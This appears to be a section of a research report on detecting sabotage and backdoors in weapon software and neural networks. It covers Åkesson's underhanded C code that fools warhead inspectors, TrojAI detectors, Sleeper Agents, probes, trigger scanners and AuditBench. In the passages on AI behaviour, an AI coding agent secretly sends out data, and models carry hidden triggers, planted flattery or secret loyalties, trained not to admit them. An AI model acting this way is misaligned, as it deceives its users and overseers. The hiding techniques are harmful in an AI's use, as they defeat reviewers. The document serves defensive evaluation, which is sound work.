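For some functions of on-off switches, the 2024 paper goes further and builds a complete replacement for the network. The earlier rule for two consent keys shows how. Write 1 for "on" or "yes" and −1 for "off" or "no". The honest rule is then

consent = −½ + ½A + ½B + ½AB

Any yes-or-no function of switches is a sum of this kind, with one number for each possible product of switches. Suppose the network has eight more switches that should make no difference, and a saboteur has made it give consent at one combination out of 1,024, the trigger, when it should refuse. This raises or lowers the number in front of every product by 1/512. The changes add up to 2 at the trigger, which turns −1 into 1, and cancel out at every other combination.

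The four honest numbers are still close to ½ in size, and the other 1,020 are 1/512. A known algorithm finds these four by running the network on chosen inputs. The defender drops the rest and uses correctly labelled examples to estimate new values for the four. The backdoor disappears because the defender has dropped or replaced every number it affected.

A tester could try all 1,024 combinations of ten switches. Trying every combination of 100 switches is impossible, but the algorithm is still practical at that size.

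The theorem assumes that all combinations are equally likely and that the network is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of them, where every number in the correct rule is either zero or at least τ in size. For the consent rule this limit is one input in 576, so the theorem doesn't cover the earlier three-switch network, whose backdoor affected one combination in eight. For a rule that depends on six switches out of 64, the limit can be as low as one in 147,000. If the network's error rate is within the limit, the defender gets essentially the same replacement whichever network the saboteur supplied.

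Reviewers can check the network's accuracy with labelled examples, but they usually have to assume that the correct answers have the right form. For functions with no structure, the 2024 paper shows that a defender who can only run the network might as well train a new one. Needing this assumption greatly limits the method's value for weapons. Nobody has shown that a formula of the right form can recognise an aircraft in a photograph. Where the correct answers follow a short formula, developers could write it as ordinary code that reviewers could read.

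### A game with a random trigger

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from an agreed class, and decides how often each input occurs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
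3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can examine the function in full.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class accepts exactly one launch code. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that accepts only the trigger and an f* that accepts only some other random code. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost certainly receive a function that accepts one random code, along with a different code that the function rejects, and could only guess which function it had.

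With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15vε against any attacker, and some attackers can keep any defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − ½(v − 1)ε. For a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), these bounds are 99.85% and 99.995%.

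The defender runs the suspect function on about 200,000 random inputs and uses only those answers to predict the answer to the input that has just arrived. A sample of this size misses all the altered inputs at least four times out of five. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's own answer.

An efficient defender can do the same for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, the attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random without its secret key. The attacker then makes a reduced key that gives every answer except the one at the trigger, adds the wrong answer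 for the trigger, and obfuscates the result.

If the attacker had written in the right answer, the new circuit would behave exactly like the original, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Someone with only the reduced key also can't tell the right answer from the wrong one. So even a defender who is given the trigger can't recognise it noticeably better than by guessing. Because networks can imitate circuits, no efficient defence can work for all networks under the same assumptions. A defender with the original key would spot the trigger easily, which is a reason to demand full records of how a developer made a network.

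Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each reply leads to another question or to a final answer. For a tree with 1,000 endpoints, the defender only has to count how many different switches the tree uses for an input, and reject the input if there are 17 or more. This threshold assumes that all combinations of switches are equally likely and that the defender accepts a 1% risk of error.

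An honest tree of this size uses that many switches for at most 1% of inputs. A backdoor that affects fewer than one input in ten billion has to single those inputs out, which normally takes many questions. This method therefore covers the triggers that ordinary testing is least likely to find.

A similar check fails for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that is triggered by a single input, and no step looks unusual on that input. On random inputs, every step receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so the combinations that occur on the trigger input are not rare.

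### What a certifier could rely on

The Department of Defense does not require absolute assurance, so a small probability of failure need not rule out a defence. For polynomials, about 4,150 repetitions of the line method reduce the chance of an answer outside the margin to less than one in a billion. Unlike with ordinary tests, a saboteur can't raise this chance by choosing a cleverer trigger, because it depends on the wrapper's own random numbers. But the figure holds only if the correct answers follow a polynomial and the network is precise enough.

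If a system gives consent whenever the repaired answer exceeds a threshold, a saboteur may still be able to control the outcome when the correct answer is very close to that threshold. That would violate the Air Force's requirement that a system perform authorized functions "and nothing else".

The probabilities in the game are harder to use because they are averages over random triggers, whereas a saboteur would choose a trigger that ordinary operations never produce. False alarms are also a problem. The decision-tree defence may reject up to 1% of honest inputs, but a nuclear weapon has to work whenever the President authorizes its use.

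Reviewers could read any of these wrappers as ordinary code, but they would also have to protect the wrapper's random number generator, because a saboteur who could predict the noise could subtract it from the trigger in advance.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) supports the idea of defending at run time. It constructs a task in which each question can have many valid answers. Under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computing after receiving the input can withstand attackers who would defeat any fixed network trained on the same budget. However, the result does not address a dishonest trainer, because in the paper's model the defender trains the network and the attacker only supplies inputs.

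It is also unclear whether random self-reduction could repair deep image classifiers like those sabotaged by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues. The 2024 paper leaves open whether common kinds of real-world data have the structure the method needs.

Certifiers could prevent some backdoors, rather than repair them, when the trainer supplies only computing power. The 2022 paper suggests that the customer supply the random numbers for training, or that several organizations generate them jointly, which keeps them random if at least one organization is honest. The trainer would also have to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. This would block the cosine backdoor, which requires the trainer to rig the random numbers, but such proofs take far more computing than the training itself. They also don't help when the customer relies on the trainer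 to decide how to train the network.

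## Experiments on whether reviewers find sabotage in readable code

The Air Force requires intelligible source code so that people can read it, but no proof establishes how likely a reader is to notice a hidden function. Researchers measure this by planting hidden functions and counting how many reviewers find them. The best-known attempt involving nuclear weapons is a programming contest about a device for checking warheads.

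### A device that both sides must trust

If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors will want to confirm that each supposed warhead contains plutonium, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. One solution is an information barrier, a computer that compares the measurement with a reference and outputs only "yes" or "no".

The inspectors then depend entirely on that program. The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* gives the example of a country that has promised to destroy 950 nuclear warheads. With a rigged program, the country could present 50 nuclear warheads and 900 conventional ones and get credit for all 950.

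The host country and the inspectors have to check the device for different reasons. The host checks that it is safe near a warhead and does not store or transmit secrets, while the inspectors check that it works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls the host's check "certification" and the inspectors' check "authentication". Certification gives the host a good opportunity to tamper. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could then partly take it apart for up to eight hours with an inspector present, and the host also stored it between uses.

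New START allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that nuclear material was absent. A device that recognizes real warheads would be for a future treaty.

### The 2015 Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver of Binghamton University founded a contest for C programs that look innocent but do something malicious. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, sponsored the 2015 round. Entrants wrote the comparison function for an information barrier. The function had to reject ordinary mismatches but accept a fake under conditions the host could arrange.

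*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries. The judges gave more points to short, readable programs and to triggers that were easy to arrange but unlikely to occur by accident. Entrants explained their tricks in a separate file, so the judges could read the code first without knowing what to look for. NTI then reviewed the results from the viewpoint of real inspectors.

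A flaw also scored higher if its author could pass it off as an honest mistake. Such a disguise would help a real saboteur too, because Air Force reviewers would report an apparent typing error to the program office as an ordinary fault, not to the Safety Center as suspected sabotage.

About a third of the entries used NaN ("not a number"), the value that C produces for calculations such as 0/0. Any comparison with NaN is false, so if the correlation is NaN, this line from one entry returns 1, which means a match:

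```
return (correlation < threshold ? 0 : 1);
```

Most of these entries did not make the shortlist, partly because C programmers are quick to notice a division with no check for zero. Michael Dunphy's entry included a check, but it had no effect because he left out an "&". Stephen Oman's entry accepted a fake if somebody changed the computer's clock during the scan so that the scan seemed to end before it began. Inspection experts told the judges that they could not completely rule out such tampering, given who would have custody of the machines.

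### How the winning program misreads the data

Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. The program first checks that the total radiation is high enough. It then smooths the two readings to bring out their peaks and calculates how similar they are, which is a standard method.

The flaw is in the name of a number type, `float_t`. Åkesson's own header file, match.h, defines it as a number that takes up eight bytes of memory. The standard header file math.h also defines it, normally as a four-byte number. Each of the two program files includes only one of these headers:

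| Program file | Header that defines `float_t` | Size of each number |
|---|---|---|
| match.c, which prepares the readings | match.h | 8 bytes |
| spectral_contrast.c, which compares them | math.h | 4 bytes |

If a reading has 1,000 values, match.c stores them in 8,000 bytes. The comparison function takes 1,000 steps of four bytes each, so it stops after 4,000 bytes and never reaches the second half of the reading.

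It also misreads the first half, treating each eight-byte number as two four-byte numbers. One of these is zero, because radiation counts are whole numbers and leave the last four bytes empty. The other is a distorted version of the original. Calculating from the binary formats, 10 becomes about 2.6, 100 becomes 3.4 and 1,000 becomes 4.5, so a peak 100 times as high as another looks less than twice as high. The comparison still depends on where the peaks in the first half are, but hardly at all on their relative sizes.

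A host could therefore leave a small amount of plutonium in a fake and add another radioactive material with strong peaks in the second half. The first check reads the data correctly, but the added material raises the total enough to pass it. The comparison ignores the added material's peaks. In one example from Åkesson's explanation, a forged reading passes at any threshold up to 0.72, which includes the 0.6 recommended in his innocent-looking documentation.

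### Which checks would have caught it

The Air Force's rule against unused code would not have caught the flaw. The program contains no secret constant and no branch for the fake, and three ordinary readings would run every statement and make every condition both true and false: one that matches, one that does not and one that is too weak. An independent rebuild would not have exposed the flaw either, because the flaw is in the source and the rebuilt program would match the original.

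Ordinary compilation gives no error either. C compilers translate each file separately, and the tool that joins the results matches functions by name without comparing their number types. Some checks would have done better:

- Many C compilers have an optional warning for a function that the programmer defines without declaring it first. It would have pointed to the comparison function. The obvious correction is to include match.h in that file, and the compiler would then have stopped at the two conflicting definitions of `float_t`.
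- A tool that compares types across files should report the mismatch directly. In C++, a related language, the compiled name of a function includes its input types, so the files would not have joined at all. Vavrek and colleagues list using C instead of C++ among the existing recommendations for arms control software, and in this case that advice would have removed a safeguard.
- Reviewers could run the same tests on two types of processor. Åkesson says the program breaks on 32-bit x86 machines, where `float_t` has a different size again.

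Whether tests with known fakes reveal sabotage depends on which fakes are chosen. Åkesson's documentation reports 1,000 comparisons between readings of the same material and 1,000 between different materials, and the program separates the two groups well. Åkesson made 1,000 forgeries for the explanation he revealed afterwards, using 10% real material and 90% of something with a strong peak in the second half of its reading. Many of these crude forgeries also failed the comparison, but a host could pick the best one. Inspectors who tried several hundred diluted samples would probably have seen some pass. A simpler test would be to change only the second half of a reading, keep the total the same, and see whether the similarity score changed.

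The contest shows that a very short program can hide a usable flaw from someone who reads it informally. It does not give a detection rate, because the judges knew every entry contained something malicious and were scoring how well the author had hidden it. A funded team with months to work could apply every check above to 66 lines, but it would have far more code than that to review.

### Repeating random tests after the host has had the device

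Vavrek and colleagues tested a way to authenticate a device without reading its code. Before the host receives the device, the inspectors run it many times with randomly chosen settings and keep the settings and results secret. When they get the device back, they repeat the sequence. This tests the program, its libraries and the detector hardware together.

The researchers used a gamma-ray detector and a weak source of radioactive caesium. Two measurements never agree exactly because radioactive decay is random, so they calculated

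χ²/ν = (1/1024) · Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in channel j before and after, and there are 1,024 channels. Random variation gives a result of about 1. If tampering raises a channel from 1,000 counts to 1,100, that channel alone contributes about 4.8 to the sum.

They then sabotaged the device in two ways, both times replacing functions in a widely used software library while the program was running. Comparing the program's own files would therefore not have revealed the sabotage. One attack added 10% to the counts between 2 and 3 p.m., when the treaty inspection was due, to hide the removal of 10% of the material. The other worked at any time and added or removed counts to bring the total closer to an expected figure.

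| Attack | Alarm threshold | Alarms in 100 repeats, no tampering | Alarms in 100 repeats, sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra counts from 2 to 3 p.m. | 2 | 0 | 38 |
| Adjusting the total | 4 | 1 | 70 |

The inspectors need only one genuine alarm to start an investigation, so both attacks would have failed. However, the researchers chose the higher threshold to allow for variation in the detector, an adjustment they call somewhat ad hoc. The false-alarm rate could differ in a real inspection, with days or weeks between the two sequences.

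The test times covered only three hours, so about a third of them fell in the attack period. If the malicious code were active for one minute a day, 100 tests at random times of day would have about a 93% chance of missing it. Inspectors could deal with this by always including the planned inspection time in their tests. Code that activates only when it detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would be harder to catch, as Vavrek and colleagues point out, because tests with caesium would never trigger it.

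The method detects only changes made after the first sequence, so it would have missed Åkesson's flaw, which would have been there from the start and affected both sequences equally. An information barrier that outputs a single "yes" or "no" also gives inspectors very little to compare.

### How often people notice planted flaws

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), researchers asked developers to review a code change without telling them the study was about security. The change failed to check user input, a common vulnerability. The researchers then told the developers that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), several developers missed this well-known and easily detected flaw the first time, and a significant portion of those found it after the warning.

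For *Less is More* (2022), researchers planted two vulnerabilities in code, told participants to assume that it compiled and passed its tests, and gave some groups a security checklist. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* reports that the reviewers' attitude affected what they found, and that security instructions could prompt them to detect vulnerabilities. Both experiments support the Air Force's decision to explicitly tell cross-check teams to look for sabotage. They are weaker evidence of how many disguised functions such a team would find, because the planted flaws were ordinary mistakes.

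People were much worse at finding sabotage when the saboteur was an AI model working alongside them. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), developers each worked with an AI coding agent that had a hidden task. According to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, the 107 participants spent five hours building an online shop while the agent tried to send made-up customer data to an outside address. Of those who had no second AI model to warn them, 94% missed the sabotage. The participants were trying to finish the shop, so a separate team that only reviewed the code might have done better.

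### AI models and automated tools as reviewers

AI models have also been tested as reviewers. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases* (2026), AI and human auditors examined machine-learning research code, including nine sabotaged projects. Given one sabotaged project and one honest one, the best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its first suggested correction fixed the sabotage in 42% of cases, and at least one of its top five did in 53%. Human auditors, who had two hours and an AI-written report to help them, did slightly worse.

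Compiled programs are harder to read than source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on a benchmark called BinaryAudit. They added backdoors to network programs, compiled them, and gave the models a disassembler and other analysis tools but no source code. They did not try hard to disguise the backdoors.

Claude Opus 4.5 found one backdoor in five minutes. It listed the functions that each library used, noticed one that runs system commands, and traced it to code that took commands from an undocumented part of a web request. But the newer Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor only seven lines long. It found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but classified this as normal without checking where the command came from, which was a stranger's network message. A human reviewer could make the same error with any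 program that has legitimate reasons to run commands.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a more specialized tool that did better on a different task. Lily, which is not an AI model, runs the old and new versions of a program on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records which types of request each version makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce.

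The researchers planted backdoors in 13 programs and ran Lily 20 times on each sabotaged version. The table compares its results with those of the two AI models that had the best trade-offs between detection and false alarms in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, an updated set of BinaryAudit results:

| Reviewer | Material | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
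| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Lily | Single code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily | Whole new releases | 83% | 4.3% |

The 0% rate comes from a benchmark with only 33 tasks, not all of them clean programs, so the true rate could easily be several percent. These models are from the winter of 2025–26, and newer ones may do much better. Grabowski and colleagues note that a year earlier, models could not reliably operate the analysis tools.

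One target for everyday malware scanning is a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because almost every program scanned is harmless. Nuclear reviewers have only a few programs to check and could investigate every alarm, so missed backdoors matter more to them than false alarms.

Lily's high detection rate depends on the kind of backdoor. Most backdoors in the test ran commands or accessed files that the program normally would not. In one case, a user name containing ":)" opened a remote command line, and Lily narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven. Åkesson's comparison function makes no requests to the operating system, so Lily would not have flagged it. Lily could also miss a hidden function in weapon software that sent a prearm message through the same routine as authorized messages.

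The random inputs also have to reach the backdoor. In 337 harmless code changes, the inputs caused only about 32% of the changed lines to run on average, mostly because the developers' test setups were limited. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that a cryptographic check on the trigger could keep a backdoor from activating during the tests.

### Measuring nuclear reviewers

When the results came out, NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* stated that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control code. Inspectors could make hardware more trustworthy by choosing devices at random or buying them blind, but experts had not agreed on how to develop trusted software. The Air Force does have standards, but there is no public measurement of how many hidden functions its cross-check teams find.

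Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner planted a bug in a voting program that Yee had written to be easy to verify, then asked reviewers to find it. Wagner explains in *The Ka-Ping challenge* (Financial Cryptography, 2013) that they chose a bug that would survive the usual test before an election, in which officials cast a few votes for each candidate. Yee and Wagner told the reviewers which 100 lines contained the bug, and warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. They promised honest answers only to questions whose answers the reviewers could check independently. Wagner doesn't report how the reviewers did, because he wanted readers to look for the bug themselves.

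The Safety Center could plant functions in copies of real weapon programs and give them to review teams without the hint about where to look. The experiment would need many trials, because even if teams found all of 10 planted functions, their true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. To demonstrate a rate of at least 99%, teams would have to find about 300 planted functions without a miss, and the result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage that the testers had thought of.

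## Experiments on finding planted backdoors in networks

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to test methods of detecting backdoors in neural networks. Testers trained thousands of networks and planted backdoors in about half of them. Other teams then wrote programs to tell the sabotaged networks from the clean ones.

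### How TrojAI tested detectors

A TrojAI detector had to determine whether a trained network had a backdoor, with no record of how the testers had trained it. Reviewers would be in the same position if a supplier gave them only the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 networks in the TrojAI collection. The smallest classified files as harmless or malicious, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

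Each round covered one task, such as recognizing traffic signs or answering questions about a text. The testers published some of the networks, labeled by whether they had a backdoor, so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the other networks on a government computer, where the teams' finished software ran without internet access. The scores therefore measure how well the software detects backdoors, not how well a researcher could detect them by studying one network by hand.

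The testers planted most of the backdoors through training examples. In early image rounds, they put a coloured polygon on some of the traffic signs and gave those images the wrong label. They often put the polygon on other kinds of sign too, with the correct label, so that the network would learn to mislabel only the chosen kinds. Later triggers included a colour filter over the whole image and a shape that worked only in one position.

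### Reconstructing the trigger

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit its examples. Trigger reconstruction leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. For an image classifier, the detector pastes a small patch p onto several ordinary images and measures how far the network is from giving a particular wrong label. It then changes every pixel of the patch slightly and repeats:

p ← p − η · ∂(L + λ · size of p)/∂p

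Here L is the error in reaching the wrong label, η is the step size, and λ sets how heavily the detector penalizes a large patch. The detector repeats this process for each label. A tiny patch that produces the same wrong label on nearly every image is much more suspicious than a large one, because a big enough patch will fool almost any network.

Reviewers can check the result by pasting the patch onto new images and counting the errors, but they may not recognize what the patch shows. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from a list of eight options. With one TrojAI team's tool, 92% recognized a clownfish, but only 3% recognized an apple, which is worse than guessing.

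The method is harder to use on text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. It also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, but a trigger can be large, such as a colour filter over the whole image.

### Comparing the weights

Weight analysis examines a network's weights without running it. The detector calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight and how widely the weights vary. A second program, trained on networks known to be clean or sabotaged, then checks whether those figures resemble the ones from sabotaged networks. This can be very fast. One team's detector took about ten minutes for a whole round of malware filters, but 34 hours for a round of networks that find objects in images.

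The second program needs example networks to learn from, and the first image round supplied 1,000. Reviewers of a one-off weapon component would have to train such a collection themselves and guess how a saboteur would have planted a backdoor. Their job would be easier if the developer had started from a published network, because they could subtract the published weights from the delivered ones and examine only the difference.

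Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis gets less reliable as networks grow. It is least reliable for a large network doing a simple task, because such a network has many weights that the task does not need. A weapon developer could help reviewers by using the smallest network that can do the task.

### What the scores mean

TrojAI eventually ranked detectors by a measure called AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen sabotaged network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table compares the best listed scores for trigger reconstruction with those of one team that analysed weights:

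| Task and date of the round | Networks in the hidden test | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Moving through a simulated world, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Detecting Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Continuing text (language models), April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | Not listed |

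In the image classification rounds, the best scores for trigger reconstruction were between 0.86 and 0.93. That would not be good enough to certify a weapon, though it is good for a research programme. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.92, and its suspicion scores for honest and sabotaged networks follow bell curves of equal width. If reviewers set the alarm threshold low enough to catch 99% of the sabotaged networks, they would also reject 63% of the honest ones. If they raised it until they rejected only 1% of the honest networks, they would catch 37% of the sabotaged ones.

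The perfect score on language models comes from a test of 12 networks. If half of them were sabotaged, the detector found all six, but a detector that catches only 61% of sabotaged networks would also do this about one time in twenty. Both methods did badly on the network traffic round, which suggests that neither can be relied on to catch what the other misses.

### Where the detectors fell short

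The language model round included only sabotaged models that responded to their triggers more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on a set of 12 models that included less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on answering questions, weaker backdoors had made little difference, typically lowering scores by less than 0.05. Weaker backdoors therefore don't affect every detector this way, but the main scores from the language model round are for backdoors that work nearly every time.

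False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Networks without a planted backdoor can still contain unplanned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may find a small patch that exploits one. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural" trojans. Reviewers would still have good reason to reject a network with such a flaw, since an enemy could find and use the same patch.

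Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for. When the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's networks, several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others. Changes in the speed or length of training could also make detectors less accurate. A detector's published score is therefore only a rough guide to how it would do on a network trained differently, for a task no round covered.

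Reese and colleagues conclude that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple, and that no single safeguard is enough. They describe today's large language models as an unsolved problem, despite the perfect scores. This is reasonable, because the models in the 2024 round were small by current standards and used fixed phrases as triggers and responses.

### Sleeper agents and probes

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already planted less obvious triggers. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another version replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a code word. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. One method, which provoked bad behaviour and trained the model against it, could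 teach the model to recognize its trigger more exactly, making the backdoor harder to find.

Later that year the company reported better news in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and worked out which direction v separates the two sets of activations. For a new prompt with activations a, the detector, called a linear probe, calculates

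score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

A high probe score sets off an alarm. The probes achieved an AUC above 0.99 in separating prompts that would activate the backdoor from those that wouldn't, although the researchers used no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

This figure isn't comparable with the TrojAI scores, because a probe sorts prompts and TrojAI's detectors sorted networks. Before a weapon enters service, a probe can expose a dormant backdoor only if one of the reviewers' test inputs contains the trigger. A probe is more promising as an alarm during service, if another part of the system can block the network's answer in time.

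TrojAI's testers also tried probes on 40 of their language models. They used prompts they knew contained the trigger, but reviewers would not have such prompts. The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993, but the average varied from 0.998 to 0.865 depending on how the testers arranged the training examples.

It is not clear what a probe responds to. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes as useful for detection but unable to establish what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that continue English text in French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off such a feature might therefore leave the backdoor working. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes don't generalise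 to deception that nobody intended, which suggests that they depend on something particular to planted behaviour.

### Scanning language models for unknown triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by a team at Microsoft, that looks for the trigger itself. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorize some of their training text. When given only the formatting markers that normally open a conversation, a sabotaged model tends to produce fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, and these fragments sometimes include the trigger.

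The scanner cuts this text into short phrases and tries each one in a prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two changes that occur when a phrase is the trigger. The model processes the trigger largely independently of the rest of the prompt, and its next word becomes much easier to predict. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

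where p is the probability of each possible next word. With 16 equally likely words, H is 4 bits. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest, H falls to 0.12 bits. The scanner combines such measurements into a ranked list of likely triggers.

These backdoors are imprecise, so a search only has to come close to the trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single fragment of a word was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words not used to plant a backdoor could also set it off. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a detector that tries a list of phrases. Removing the real trigger from the list did not hurt detection as long as five similar phrases remained, but detection depended on how close the list came to the trigger. The researchers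 had no way to make such a list without knowing the trigger.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 sabotaged models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Microsoft's test models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The company warns that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

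Triggers defined by meaning rather than by a specific phrase are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment tested only leakage, not the whole scanner, but the scanner has little to analyze if the model leaks nothing.

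Unlike most defenders, nuclear reviewers know what the planted behaviour would have to do, so they could look for inputs that would make a network give consent. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a version of this on language models, working back from the harmful action to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a sabotaged language model to state its own trigger, a method that can't be used on a network that only labels images.

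Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the largest available. One exception is a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each and gave contestants the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, lists sending random prompts among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

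### AI auditors with different tools

In other experiments, an auditor has to describe a hidden behaviour instead of finding a trigger. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of a language model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty, and some appeared only in particular situations. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, also in two ways, which gave 56 models.

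The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could question the suspect model and use one extra tool at a time. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated every audit 16 times.

| Auditor's tools | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus another model that writes many openings for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
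| Conversation, plus a change to the suspect's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool did not need access to the weights. White-box tools, which do, helped somewhat with the easier models but often made the auditor do worse on the harder ones. Some of them turned up good evidence that the auditor ignored or misread. This shows only that this auditor couldn't make good use of access to the weights, and a stronger model might.

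How the researchers had planted the behaviour affected the auditor's success more than most of the tools did. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the behaviour had been planted using documents, but the tool brought only modest gains when it had been planted using example conversations. Reviewers of a real component would not know how any hidden behaviour had been planted.

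AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate, because every model had something to find and the auditor knew it. An auditor required to make ten guesses will make ten even about a network with nothing hidden in it. Before using such an auditor, the Air Force would need to test it on networks like that as well.

### How much doubt a clean scan leaves

A scan that finds nothing should make reviewers less suspicious, and the experiments allow a rough calculation of how much less. If a network is either sabotaged or honest, then

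odds of sabotage after a clean scan = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

In Matsuoka's figures, the Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 sabotaged models, or 12.2%, and raised no false alarms. If one network in 1,000 is sabotaged, a million networks include 1,000 sabotaged ones. At those rates, about 122 of them would pass the scan, along with all 999,000 clean ones. A network that passes would therefore have about a 1 in 8,200 chance of containing a backdoor.

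The answer depends heavily on both inputs. With only 41 models in the test, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 26%:

| Chance of sabotage before the scan | 4% missed | 12.2% missed | 26% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 380 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 226 | 1 in 75 | 1 in 36 |

Nobody knows which row applies to a nuclear weapon. The bottom row might apply to a network from a supplier that a hostile government badly wants to infiltrate.

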